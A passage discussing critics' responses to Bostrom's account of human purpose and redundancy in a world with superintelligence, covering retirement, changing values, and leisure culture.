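Some critics think people depend less on being needed than this worry implies. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and complains that Bostrom mentions this only briefly although it is stronger than his main points. The review also says Bostrom uses retirement and the absence of child labour to show that not working need not be a sign of failure. Alexander observes that most people today do not make a unique contribution to the world and could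 go on living ordinary lives in utopia while feeling much better.

The studies of retirement support this view up to a point. But those pensioners had once been needed, and children can expect to be needed later. In a world of deep redundancy, people born after the change would never have been needed and could not expect to be. Restrepo's phrase about being missed leaves out that people can be missed for reasons other than their work. Parents would miss a small child terribly although the child does no useful work, and adults who stopped being useful could likewise still matter to those who love them.

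Hanson questions whether present-day feelings are relevant. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he writes that Bostrom's question concerns people very like Bostrom, academics in rich Western countries, and that others might care more about honour or having many descendants. He expects values in the distant future to be very different from ours. An article in Arena Magazine likewise describes it as odd that Bostrom imagines people keeping their old desires in a world where they can change them at will. These criticisms are more persuasive about people ten thousand years from now than about the first generation to live with superintelligence. If the change came quickly, that generation would have grown up wanting careers and expecting others to depend on them.

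For that generation, the more urgent problem might be shallow redundancy, which Hammerton says Bostrom regards as "relatively superficial". Bostrom proposes a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, conversation and other pursuits without needing a job. Hammerton finds this discussion persuasive and praises its historical examples. But most of the book is about deep redundancy, which Hammerton expects many readers to consider a low priority. Bostrom defends this focus by arguing that people may soon have to make large decisions about the future, and that extreme cases help them find out what they value. Hammerton thinks Bostrom should have returned to these reasons and shown how the book's more speculative passages served them.

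The argument against AI supplying purpose is much weaker in shallow redundancy, because many useful things would still need doing. An AI would not have to leave tasks undone on purpose to help a retired bookkeeper who wanted to be useful. It could tell her that a man two streets away has no one to sit with him during chemotherapy, or that the local choir is two altos short.
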